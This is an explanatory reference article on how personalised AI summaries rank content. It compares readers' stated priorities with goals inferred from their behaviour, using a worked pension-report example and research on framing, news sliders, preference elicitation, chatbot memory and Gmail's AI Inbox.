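# Stated Priorities and Inferred Goals in Personalised AI Summaries

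## What a summary emphasises and whose priorities it can follow

An AI summary is a short text that a language model produces from something longer, such as a report, an inbox or a day's news. A personalised summary is one that the system adjusts to its reader, so two people who submit the same document can get different summaries. Such systems are in ordinary use. For example, Mehta (2026) reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that Google was extending Gmail's AI Inbox to work accounts in the US in October 2026.

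Every summary must leave out some of its source and put the rest in order, so it ranks the content even when nobody chose the ranking. The ranking can follow priorities the reader has stated or goals the system has inferred from the reader's behaviour. These often agree, but difficulties arise when they differ.

A reader called Dana asks an assistant to summarise her pension fund's annual report. She says she cares most about fees, followed by investment returns. The assistant also has her reading history, which suggests an interest in ethical investing. The report contains four pieces of news: fees have gone up, returns have gone down, the fund has changed its ethical holdings, and members must act by a deadline if they want to keep a guarantee. A summary based on Dana's request would start with the fees, while one based on her reading history would start with the ethical holdings.

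### The four levers of emphasis

A summary emphasises content by making readers more likely to notice it than other content, through selection, order, space and wording.

Selection is the bluntest way a summary can emphasise some things over others, since a reader can't notice what isn't there. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarise the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and tracked which questions about each document could still be answered from the summary. Whatever remains at 10 words is, in effect, what the model ranks highest. For abstracts of clinical trials, even the shortest summaries included the focus of the study and the condition under treatment, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared at 100 words or more.

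Each model's ranking was almost perfectly stable from run to run, but it poorly matched what experts in the relevant fields said was important. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was 0.24, compared with 0.22 for a baseline that filled its summaries with randomly chosen text. Three physicians all gave 5 out of 5 to the question of which significant statistical results a trial reports, but the summaries' emphasis on that question, converted to the same scale, was 2.5. Stronger models did not always match the experts better. A large Llama model had the best score, 0.35, while GPT-4o scored 0.25 and the much weaker OLMo 0.26. The models date from 2024 and earlier, so newer ones may do better.

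The experts did not agree much with each other either. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meeting transcripts and at only 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers. Part of this disagreement probably reflects their personal interests. This is the best argument for personalising summaries, because if competent readers want different things from the same document, no single ranking will suit them all.

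*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) distinguishes two related ways that order affects readers. Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information received, and primacy is the tendency to remember what came first and decide on that basis. In *First Impressions* (2026), people saw an AI summary either before or after user reviews. The summary had a larger effect on their attitudes and intention to buy when it came first, whereas the reviews had about the same influence in either position. The order of items within a summary probably matters in a similar way, but this is an extrapolation, because the experiment varied the position of the whole summary.

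The order of the source material also affects what a summary emphasises, regardless of who will read it. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), a model's summaries of several articles leaned towards the vocabulary and line of argument of whichever article it was given first. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found a milder effect in single documents, with summaries favouring the early part of the source in 10.12% of cases. So if Dana's fund opens its report with a letter about ethical holdings, E may be favoured for reasons unrelated to Dana.

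Giving each part of a source equal space, measured in words, does not always give it equal emphasis in the summary. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, describes a test in which each source was split into a beginning, a middle and an end. Each part was summarised separately with about a third of the word budget, and the results were joined. With one Llama model on product reviews, coverage of the source improved, but the share of summaries that resembled the beginning noticeably more than the middle rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. The researchers tested 18 remedies for this and other distortions, and none worked in every case.

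Wording can tilt a summary even when its selection, order and use of space are fair. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives two one-sentence summaries of the same BBC article. The human-written one reports a study's finding that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The machine-written one describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both can be consistent with the facts, but the second can also influence how the reader feels about them. Across 27 systems, the larger models often framed the news in this sense more than the human writers did. In political news, the human rate was already about 53%, and nearly all of the more capable models exceeded it. A jury of three language models supplied most of the labels, with a correction based on 320 expert judgements, so the exact rates are less reliable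 than the comparison. Most of the systems are also old.

Shifts of tone are common and can affect decisions. Alessa and colleagues found that summaries changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of cases. For example, one review praised a tablet in its first paragraph but ended with the buyer returning it. An automatic classifier rated the review neutral and its summary negative. The researchers also gave 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for the originals. The researchers had picked examples with extreme changes of framing, so an average summary would presumably have a smaller effect.

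### Stated priorities, inferred goals and profiles

A model will rank content in any case, and its default ranking fits human readers badly, so *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* recommends giving it explicit signals about which content has priority. Such signals are one way to get a better ranking. A stated priority is what a reader has told the system to put first, in a request, a setting or an answer to a question, such as Dana's "fees, then returns".

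An inferred goal is something a reader hasn't said they want, but that a system concludes they want based on their behaviour, history or context. The assistant concluded from what Dana had read that she wanted news of ethical holdings, though she had never asked for it.

These are the two ends of a range, and much of what a real system uses falls between them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* describes a product, retired in mid-2026, that covered most of the range. Pulse did research overnight and delivered a set of short visual summaries in the morning. Users could type what they wanted to see the next day, or give a summary a thumbs up or down. The system also drew on stored memories and past chats and, if the user allowed it, on email and calendar. The table below shows how the range might look in Dana's case.

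| Signal | What Dana might have done | What the system still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Typed request | Asked for fees first, then returns | How much room to leave for everything else |
| Saved setting | Told the assistant months ago to lead with costs in financial documents | Whether she still wants that |
| Thumbs-down | Marked last year's summary as poor | What she disliked about it |
| Click | Opened an article on ethical funds | Whether the subject drew her, or only the headline |
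| Old chat | Once asked how funds screen out arms makers | Whether the question has any bearing on her pension |

The thumbs-down is hard to classify because Dana sends it on purpose, as she would a request, but it carries so little content that the system has to supply most of the meaning. Old chats are difficult for a different reason, since they may contain things the reader really did say, but in another setting. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The user stated the preference, but the system has to infer that it is relevant to today's lunch, which is probably a good inference. Applying a statement in a new setting is always partly a guess, and more of one the more the setting differs from the original.

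Systems that personalise regularly keep a profile, which is a stored set of conclusions about a reader that the system reuses from one summary to the next. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes one example, the "memory summary", which is a high-level and possibly incomplete account of what ChatGPT may use to personalise its answers. OpenAI distinguishes it from custom instructions, which are guidance the user writes directly.

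A profile can easily mix what a reader said with what a system inferred. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalised models, includes the prompt that the researchers used to have GPT-4o write a "user portrait" from each person's demographic data, self-written preferences and conversation history. The prompt includes instructions to "infer unstated or hidden preferences based on behavior and feedback" and to keep objective facts clearly separate from inferred conclusions. The second instruction matters because if Dana's profile reads "interested in fees and ethical investing", it doesn't show that she stated one interest and never mentioned the other.

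Profiles also stay fixed while readers' interests change. For this reason, *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) separates a static persona from a reading history, the sequence of documents that a person reads and skips over time. Someone whose persona includes European football is unlikely to read only football highlights every week. Dana's interest in ethical investing may be a lasting commitment, or it may only reflect last month's reading.

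### A model of Dana's summary

A small model can quantify how much she loses from the choice of ranking. The model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that Dana skims. She is certain to read the first item closely, and the chance falls to 0.6 for the second, 0.3 for the third and 0.1 for the fourth. Each item also has a weight for how much it matters to her, and the weights add up to 1. Her request translates into the stated weights F 0.60, R 0.20, E 0.15 and D 0.05. Her reading history yields the inferred weights E 0.60, R 0.20, F 0.15 and D 0.05, which are the same numbers with F and E exchanged. To score a summary, multiply the reading chance at each position by the weight of the item that sits there, and add up the results:

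score = Σ (chance of close reading at a position × weight of the item in that position)

The score is the share of what matters to Dana that she can expect to read closely. If the stated weights are right, the two candidate orders compare as follows.

| Position | Reading chance | Order F, R, E, D | Order E, R, F, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | F: 1.0 × 0.60 = 0.600 | E: 1.0 × 0.15 = 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.6 | R: 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.120 | R: 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.120 |
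| 3 | 0.3 | E: 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 | F: 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.1 | D: 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | D: 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |
| Score | | 0.770 | 0.455 |

No order scores higher than 0.77. Whenever a heavier item sits below a lighter one, swapping them raises the score by the difference in reading chance times the difference in weight, so the best order runs from the heaviest item to the lightest. The two summaries differ only in the positions of F and E, so the gap between their scores is (1.0 − 0.3) × (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.315. The worst possible order, D, E, R, F, scores 0.26.

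If the inferred weights are right instead, the two scores are exactly swapped. The arithmetic shows how much a summary's score drops when it follows the wrong weights, but not which weights are wrong. Blending the two sets still requires deciding how far to trust each.

The size of the gap depends on the assumption that Dana skims. If she read all four items closely, every order would score 1 and the ranking would hardly matter. The model also leaves out how much space each item gets and how it is worded. It does cover selection, since an item that the summary omits has a reading chance of zero. Omitting the deadline lowers the score by only 0.005 under either set of weights, even though missing the deadline could lose Dana the guarantee. She did not ask about a deadline because she did not know there was one, and her reading history could hardly have revealed an interest in it.

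Both summaries can consist of the same four true sentences. Both would pass a factual accuracy check against the annual report, and a coverage check, because all four items are present. Pastorino and Moosavi make the same complaint about standard evaluation, which tests whether a summary is accurate, coherent and complete but can miss a slant in one that is all three. The annual report can't show which of Dana's two summaries is better, because that depends on what Dana wants.

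## What readers can tell a system about their priorities, and what they leave out

Readers can state a priority in a request, through a setting or by answering the system's question. A request can contain anything the reader can put into words, but the reader has to think of it. A setting, such as a slider or a saved instruction, takes little effort and applies until the reader changes it, but it covers only the options a designer provided. A question saves the reader from thinking of the topic, but it takes time and the system may ask about the wrong thing.

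Readers who state a priority know they have done so, can change it, and can check the summary against it. If Dana asks for fees first and the summary opens with ethical holdings, she can see that the assistant didn't follow her request. But if the assistant chose that opening because of her reading history, she has no request to check it against, and may well assume that the ethical holdings were the fund's biggest news.

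Readers who can check a summary won't necessarily do so. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock, with requirements that the assistant's answer had to meet. Half got the answer straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, then got an answer that followed those preferences. Two of every three answers broke one of the requirements. For example, the assistant might suggest a lock that suited someone's preference for installing it themselves but would take two weeks to arrive, when the deadline was one week.

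People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they reviewed the assistant's answers for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 60% of answers unchanged, compared with 46%. Some of this difference was reasonable because their answers fit their preferences better, but they also accepted 52% of the faulty answers, compared with 39%. They were more likely to accept a fault in a part of the answer that a question had covered (60%) than in other parts (43%). Seeing their preference respected may have convinced them that the rest of that part was right too. The tasks were decisions rather than summaries, but Dana could make the same mistake. If the assistant asks her about fees and then puts fees first, she may not check whether it got the fees right.

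### An experiment with news sliders

The most detailed evidence on what people do with settings comes from *News Customization with AI* (2025), for which Chopra, Haaland and colleagues built a news app. The app used GPT-4o models to summarise Associated Press stories in about 300 words, which was the Regular version. The models then rewrote this version in up to seven other ways: Liberal, Conservative, More Positive, More Negative, Entertaining, Less Complex and Facts Only, which removed opinion. Readers with access to the sliders could switch the whole app to another version at any time.

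The sliders changed the wording but not which stories appeared. For one story about Republican politicians' worries over government reforms led by Elon Musk, the More Negative headline included the phrase "Chaos and GOP Backlash", while the Entertaining version described Musk's role as "a plot twist worthy of Silicon Valley". An automated check found that the rewrites kept 96.5% of the core facts. The researchers also asked 1,169 people to compare rewrites with the Regular version. About 80% correctly identified which article was more entertaining, more positive, more negative or less complex. About 70% were correct for the political and Facts Only versions, where guessing would give 50%.

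To test demand, the researchers described the app to 5,005 Americans and mentioned the sliders to two thirds of them. Mentioning the sliders raised the download rate from 6.8% to 9.6%, an increase of about 40%. The increase was almost the same whether the sliders offered political slants or Facts Only.

The main experiment had 3,478 participants, who all downloaded the app before learning whether they would have sliders. Close to 1,500 got them. Half could choose Liberal or Conservative, and the other half could choose Facts Only instead. The remaining participants, nearly 2,000, formed a control group. Each saw a single version, picked at random, without a label or any hint that other versions existed. For ten days the researchers paid everyone $1 for each day they read at least three articles, but nothing for using the sliders. Participants could then keep using the app for another ten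 days without pay.

When Facts Only was available, readers spent 46% of their time in it and 18% in Regular. When the political versions were available instead, readers spent 37% of their time in Regular. Democrats and Republicans each spent about a quarter of their time in the version that leaned their way (24% in Liberal for Democrats and 25% in Conservative for Republicans). Readers spent 2% of their time in More Negative.

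Regular was the default, so its 37% share could partly reflect people not bothering to change it. Facts Only can't have benefited from this, because readers had to select it. Its name may have helped, since few people would object to facts. But the name can't explain everything, because control-group members who had complained beforehand that news was too opinionated used the app more in the unpaid period if they happened to get Facts Only, even though they weren't told what it was.

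Readers with sliders also tended to choose versions that addressed their earlier complaints. Those who had called the news too complex spent more time in the Less Complex version, and those who had called it too liberal spent more time in the Conservative version. The relationships were modest, but they suggest that people can say something useful about the news they want and then choose accordingly.

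### What reading time failed to show

The control group's reading time would have suggested very different priorities. Once the payments stopped, the group divided its time fairly evenly among the versions. In the comparison that included Facts Only, the shares ranged from 12% for More Positive to 21% for Facts Only, while an equal split would have been about 17%. More Negative got almost as much reading time as Facts Only, so a system that recorded only reading time would have treated negative news as suiting readers about as well as neutral news.

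But the people who got More Negative were less satisfied with their news than people with sliders, by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. They kept reading it, though hardly anyone picked that version when given the choice. Chopra and colleagues link this to a theory that people often choose on impulse what they would not want on reflection.

People in the control group never chose between versions. Each person saw only one, and may have read it for the events it covered, whatever the wording. The even split therefore doesn't show that choices between clearly labelled options are misleading. Time spent in a slider setting is also a record of behaviour, but the people using the slider knew what the options were. This limits what the result shows about behaviour in general, but not what it shows about personalised summaries, because their readers also usually see one version and none of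 the alternatives.

The benefits of the sliders were small. Satisfaction rose by 0.19 standard deviations when the options included Facts Only and by 0.09 when they included the political versions. Control participants who got Regular, Less Complex or Facts Only were about as satisfied as people with sliders, so a good default might have achieved most of the gain. Satisfaction was also self-reported, and *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a review that shares two authors with the experiment, warns that such reports depend on how the question is framed and which answers seem socially acceptable.

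The sliders had no detectable effect on political polarisation, whether measured as hostility towards the other side or as disagreement about policy. They didn't affect knowledge either. On a 15-question quiz about stories from the app, the control group averaged 8 correct answers, and people with sliders did about the same. This is unsurprising, because everyone had access to the same events. The experiment didn't test letting people choose which events to read about or what comes first within a summary, and both might have had larger effects.

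### Finding priorities by asking

Readers only have to recognise what they want when they use labelled sliders, but to write a request they have to describe it, and they often leave out things they care about. Asking them questions can help. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) reported early evidence that questions from a language model sometimes capture people's preferences more accurately, and with less effort, than prompts people write themselves.

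In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can learn a reader's unstated preferences for a summary by asking questions. GPT-4o played a reader with three hidden preferences about a text. The model under test could ask one question per turn, for up to ten turns, and wrote a new summary after each answer. The conversation ended in success once another copy of GPT-4o judged that the summary met all three preferences.

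The preferences were mostly about emphasis. One article was about Theia, a stray dog that survived being hit by a car and buried in a field. The simulated reader wanted the summary to put Theia's medical details ahead of the emotional story, to stress the fundraising for her care more than the sequence of events, and to give equal attention to a similar case in Tampa, Florida. The table shows how often each model met all three preferences.

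| Type of text | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 78% | 80% | 76% | 53% |
| Physics papers | 80% | 83% | 93% | 47% |
| Wikipedia articles | 67% | 71% | 76% | 64% |
| Patents | 80% | 64% | 60% | 44% |

Averaged over the whole table, the models failed about 30% of the time, even with ten questions to find three preferences. These models are small or old, and current ones would probably do better.

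Part of the difficulty is choosing the right question. In a related task, a simulated traveller who avoided spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o mini started with broad questions and learned about this preference on its third question. Qwen asked about regional dishes and festivals, and needed five questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) proposes training models to ask general questions first. The method starts with a full user profile and removes one detail at a time, beginning with the most specific. For each detail, a model writes a question that would recover it. Training on these questions in reverse order teaches a model to begin with the general ones.

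Models also mishandle users' answers, so asking better questions wouldn't be enough. In the task that included the restaurant example, models most often erred by neglecting or contradicting a preference the user had already revealed, or by applying it only partly. If this happens in summaries too, Dana could state her priority clearly and still get a summary that doesn't fully follow it.

Tsaknakis and colleagues also tried a version in which the simulated reader saw a draft summary at each turn and could comment on it instead of answering the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the two models in this test, then succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the text. Real readers may also find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to describe a good summary in advance. But the researchers doubt that many would make the effort, and someone who has to correct several drafts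 loses much of the time the summary was meant to save.

Both sets of results probably overstate how well the models would do with real readers. The simulated reader had a list of its preferences, while a real one may have only a vague sense of them. A real assistant also has no judge to tell it when to stop asking. In a separate check on the restaurant-type task, the judge followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations. The preference for more about the Tampa case is also odd, because a reader would already have to know that the article mentioned it, and people usually ask for a summary of something they haven't read.

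### Interests missing from the list

Stated interests are also incomplete in everyday use. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared the news categories that mobile app users listed as interests with the articles they opened over six months. Of the 698 users with enough data, 77.22% had listed the category they clicked on most.

The match between users' lists and their clicks is partly due to chance, because a few popular categories attract most of the clicks and appear on many users' lists. When Park gave each user someone else's list, the match rate was still 61.54%. With random lists of the same length, weighted towards popular categories, it was 54.81%. The rate for users' own lists was about 16 percentage points higher than the first figure and about 22 points higher than the second.

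A second measure compared the whole list with the three categories that each user clicked on most, or fewer if they had clicked on fewer:

overlap = number of categories in both sets ÷ number of categories in either set

The average overlap was 0.228, compared with 0.161 and 0.137 for the same two chance baselines. For example, if a user lists three categories and clicks mostly on three, with only one in common, the overlap is one shared category out of five different ones, or 0.2.

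The measure penalises long lists. Someone who lists eight categories, including all three of their favourites, scores only 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375. The data are also thin, as many users clicked on very little. Among those with at least ten clicks, the average rose to 0.310. Even so, the lists seem to capture people's main interest much better than they capture the full range of what people open.

The clicks don't prove the lists wrong. About 65% of the clicks came through headline sections, so they partly reflect what the app displayed prominently. A click also shows only that someone opened an article, not that they read it or were glad they did. Dana's assistant should therefore treat "fees, then returns" as good evidence about what she wants first and weaker evidence that she wants nothing else. The figures come from a single app and could be quite different elsewhere.

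### Old statements and unknown content

A statement may be accurate when a reader makes it and wrong a year later. Park couldn't measure how much this contributed to the mismatch, because the app stored only the current version of each profile. Other evidence suggests that people are slow to update their choices. Capozza and colleagues describe a field experiment by Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, who found that the pages people follow on Facebook are more extreme and less reliable than the ones they say they want. Part of the reason is that revising the list is a hassle. When the researchers asked people to choose again, what they read became less slanted, and the effect persisted.

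Following a page is much like saving a setting, so summary settings could become outdated in the same way. In the news app, readers moved the sliders much less after briefly experimenting with them. They may have found what they wanted, or they may have stopped bothering. Leaving settings unchanged matters little over three weeks, but an instruction that Dana saved last year could easily be out of date. A system could reduce the problem by recording when she gave each instruction and occasionally asking her whether it still applies.

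Asking again won't help with content that the reader doesn't know exists, such as the deadline in Dana's pension report. Suppose that, had she known about it, she would have given it a weight of 0.50, fees 0.30, returns 0.12 and ethical holdings 0.08. With the same chances of close reading as before (1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), the order based on her request puts the deadline last and scores

1.0 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.446

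Putting the deadline first, then fees, returns and ethical holdings, would score 0.724. The weights are invented, but the loss occurs even though the assistant did exactly what Dana asked.

If the assistant asked an open question such as "What matters most to you?", she would only give the same answer. It would have to ask something based on the report itself, such as whether she has a guarantee that she will lose unless she acts. But to ask that, it must already have decided that the deadline might matter to her, and she said nothing to suggest that it might.

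## How systems infer a reader's goals and how often they are right

An assistant that puts the deadline near the top of Dana's summary needs a basis for inferring that it matters to her. Her emails might mention that she plans to retire soon, or her history might show that she read last year's letter about the guarantee twice. The assistant could also ignore Dana's data and assume that she, like most people, wants to hear about a deadline that could cost her money.

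Systems that infer goals from a reader's data usually work in four steps. They first collect signals, such as clicks, messages or the contents of the screen. They turn these into a description of what the reader wants, either a lasting profile or a goal for the current task. A language model then writes a summary with that description in its instructions. The system may then revise the description based on the reader's reaction. Each step can fail separately, so good results at one step are little evidence that the others work.

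*Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with the writing step. Its method has a model answer nine questions about a reader's background, needs and responsibilities before choosing which facts from a meeting to include. The answers draw on a description of the reader, which someone can supply or the model can infer from the transcript. The method lowered the score from 3 to 2 on a five-point scale of how badly a summary failed to match the reader's goals. But a language model assigned the scores by judging each summary against a description of the reader, so the result shows a better fit to the descriptions, which is useful only if they are accurate.

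### Gmail's AI Inbox

Gmail's AI Inbox applies this process to email. It has two sections, which Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* calls "Suggested to-dos" and "Topics to catch up on". It judges who matters most to a user by whom the user emails often, who is in the user's contacts and what relationships it can infer from message content, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. A user usually saves a contact deliberately, but may email someone often only because that person is a demanding client.

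Google says that high-stakes items, such as a bill due tomorrow or a dentist's reminder, then rise to the top. A system could rank both highly just by knowing that people generally want to pay bills on time and keep appointments. The same general knowledge would be enough to find Dana's deadline, so success with such items doesn't show that a system understands a particular reader.

AI Inbox can find things that a reader would not think to ask for. Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026) gives the example of a warning about unauthorised parking in an email with the subject line "A new post has been added to the wall". The reviewer, who gets many such emails from a residents' forum, might have missed it.

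The reviewer also found AI Inbox inconsistent. Its lists sometimes looked bare, and when the reviewer and a partner received the same emails, it sometimes highlighted them for only one person. This could be a mistake, or good personalisation if only that person needed to act, and a reader who sees only the result can't easily tell which.

AI Inbox considers only emails in Gmail's Primary tab. If Gmail files a message from Dana's pension fund under Promotions, AI Inbox won't show it, even if it has inferred her goals correctly. In June 2026, the reviewer couldn't choose which emails it should always or never show, but could use a menu to give feedback on individual tasks.

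An earlier Android Authority article reported that AI Inbox also uses reading, archiving and deleting as signs that someone has already seen a task. These actions are useful for clearing a list, but they are ambiguous evidence of goals. If Dana archives an electricity bill, she has probably paid it, and it would be a mistake to conclude that she doesn't care about bills.

According to Mehta, AI Inbox was still limited to English-speaking users in the US when it reached work accounts in October 2026, and people with personal accounts needed a Google AI subscription. Google's announcement doesn't include a figure for how often the feature picks the right emails.

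### What chatbots remember

More evidence is available about the profiles that chatbots build, because users can download their data and give it to researchers. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the US. A memory is a short statement about the user that ChatGPT saves for later conversations. The researchers searched the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory". They found a request in 4% of cases and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. The search could have missed requests that were worded differently, but probably too few to alter the conclusion that most memories were created without a request.

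Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same split among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They classed over 95% of memories as automatic, even after allowing for misspellings and searching in several languages.

These percentages show who decided to save a memory, not who supplied its content. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each memory with the user's messages and earlier memories. It judged that 77% were directly stated or paraphrased, 14% were logical inferences, and 9% had weak support or none. Some of the 9% may have been accurate, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

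The researchers also report a higher figure, 84%, for memories directly grounded in users' text. This figure comes from matching words, a weaker test because a memory can reuse someone's words and still get the meaning wrong. For example, one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved the memory "User likes Nirvana." The guess is reasonable, but the person might have been looking for a present for someone else.

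About half of the memories in these profiles (52%) contained psychological information, and 73% of those recorded a desire, a category that covers preferences, wishes and goals. Nearly four in ten of all memories therefore described something the user supposedly wanted.

Some of these desires may not have lasted. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT tended to turn temporary symptoms into lasting diagnoses, and it could also treat a passing interest as a lasting one.

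Both studies looked at memories that ChatGPT saved one at a time. OpenAI has since introduced a process called "dreaming", which combines many conversations in the background, and its error rates may differ. Researchers also know more about what memories contain than about how they affect summaries. In April 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* noted that no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the way chatbots present news.

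### Why profiles come out generic

A profile can also be accurate but useless. Suppose an assistant reads everything Dana has saved about pensions and concludes that she cares about costs, returns and clear explanations. This is true of her and of almost every other member of her pension fund, so it gives the assistant no reason to write her a different summary.

Li and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Comparative Personalization for Multi-document Summarization*, argue that this happens because most systems study each person in isolation, although what is distinctive about someone only becomes clear by comparison with other people. Their method takes five texts that a person has written, such as news articles or book reviews, and for each one finds the most different text on the same topic by somebody else. A language model then describes what sets the person apart in style and in choice of content.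 If the topics differed, the model might mistake a difference in subject for a difference in taste.

In one example, the profile without comparisons described a writer as conversational, well structured and easy to follow, which would fit many journalists. The profile with comparisons described the writer as more measured than others, who might use sensational language or appeal to emotion. But the improvement was small on average. The similarity between different people's profiles fell from 82.5 to 80.9, on a scale where 100 means identical.

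To test whether the resulting summaries were personal, Li and Chaturvedi had a model summarise the same documents for two people, then had a second model match each person's own writing to the right summary. When the second model judged by choice of content, it succeeded for 45% to 57% of the news summaries, depending on which model had written them. The test is imperfect, since the second model was right only 72% of the time even when it compared texts that the two people had written themselves.

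A rival method did far better on this test, with a success rate of over 99%, but only because it had stopped summarising properly, and many of its summaries resembled the person's profile more than the source documents. On news, it scored about 23 out of 100 for factual support, compared with 98 for Li and Chaturvedi's method. Any measure of personalisation therefore needs a check against the source, because a system can easily score well by writing about a reader's known interests even when the document doesn't cover them.

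The study built its profiles from what people had written, and Li and Chaturvedi acknowledge that for news, clicks or likes would be closer to real use. A journalist's articles may reflect an editor's assignments more than personal interests. Still, the argument for comparing a person with others should apply to reading too. If every member of Dana's fund opened the article about fees, but only Dana and a few others opened the one about ethical holdings, the second click is better evidence of Dana's own priorities.

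### Goals inferred from the screen

Another approach is to infer only what someone is trying to do right now, instead of building a lasting profile. Lam, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Just-In-Time Objectives* that this is easier, just as a short enough piece of a curve is nearly straight. Someone's philosophy of writing is hard to describe, but their screen may make it obvious that they are trying to shorten an introduction.

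Their system takes a screenshot and has a model list the user's likely goals, each with a name, a short description and a weight from 1 to 10 for its importance. The system adds a goal to the instructions for generating several possible outputs, then to the instructions for scoring them, so that it can pick the output that serves the goal best. Including the goal in the scoring matters because it changes which output counts as good. When the researchers had a model score the outputs without being given the goal, its choices agreed only modestly with the system's.

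If Dana had her pension report open next to a spreadsheet of fund charges, this method would probably put fees first, whatever she had read last month. A mistake would also do less harm than one in a profile, since the system infers a new goal for each task. But a screenshot would include her retirement plans or the guarantee only if they were on the screen.

In the largest experiment, 205 people submitted 410 screenshots, two each, of moments when they might want help from AI. For each screenshot, they rated the system's top guess at their goal from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average rating was 1.92, and 76.6% of the guesses got one of the two highest ratings. This is impressive for guesses based on a single screenshot, but people chose which screenshots to submit and may have picked moments when their goal was easy to see.

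The participants then chose their most important goal for each task. They could pick one of the system's three best guesses, which appeared in random order, or write their own.

| Goal chosen as most important | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| System's first guess | 42.9% |
| System's second guess | 29.5% |
| System's third guess | 25.4% |
| Goal the participant wrote | 2.2% |

The first guess was the most popular, but participants preferred something else in 57.1% of cases. This is compatible with the high accuracy ratings, because people often have several goals at once. Dana cares about ethical holdings, so she might well rate that guess as accurate and still want to read about fees first. A summary has to put something at the top, so accuracy ratings are too generous a test for it. The share of first guesses that people ranked first is more informative, although some of the three guesses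 may have been so similar that the choice hardly mattered.

Picking a suggested goal takes less effort than writing one, so Lam and colleagues warn against concluding that the system found the right goal 97.8% of the time just because so few people wrote their own. In a separate study, they also noticed that people were quick to confirm a suggested goal unless it was clearly wrong.

The system then produced three kinds of output for each task: descriptions of relevant expertise, designs for software tools, and feedback. In 66% to 71% of cases, participants preferred these to the outputs of the same model given the same screenshot but no explicit goal. But the system was working from the goal participants had just picked, so these figures show the value of an inferred goal after the user has confirmed it.

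A smaller study with 14 people comes closer to testing inference alone, because participants didn't pick a goal first. The system's outputs won in 71% to 86% of comparisons. But the study used only screenshots that showed tasks suited to AI help and gave enough context, so the system may do worse in ordinary use.

Neither study required people to write down a goal before seeing the suggestions, or compared outputs based on inferred goals with outputs based on goals people wrote themselves. The experiments therefore show that using an inferred goal is better than using no explicit goal, but they don't show whether it is better than asking the user. A sentence from the user might have improved the baseline just as much. To find out, researchers could have people write their goal first, generate one output from it and another from the inferred goal, and ask which is better without revealing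 the source.

Inference might still do better in such a test in some cases, because people can't always say what they want. One participant in a separate study of writing tasks started without any goals and said of a suggestion, "I just didn't know until I saw it". The remark doesn't show whether the system found a need that was already there or gave the participant a new goal.

### Learning from ratings

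A system can also start with a poor guess and improve it using feedback. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) does this for summaries of product reviews. The system first groups sentences from many reviews by meaning and treats each group as an aspect of the product, with ten aspects for beauty products. Each user has a weight for every aspect, and the weights add up to 1, as in the model of Dana's summary.

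The system scores each sentence by how well its aspects match the user's weights, and penalises sentences that repeat what it has already selected. A language model then turns the chosen sentences into a summary. For the same washcloth, a user who cares about appearance might read about bright colours and gifts, while one who cares about performance might read about how well it exfoliates.

After each summary, the user gives a rating between 0 and 1. The system compares it with the user's recent ratings and changes the weights as follows:

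new weight = old weight × e^(learning rate × (rating − usual rating) × share of the summary)

A better rating than usual raises the weights of whatever the summary emphasised, and a worse one lowers them. The system then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

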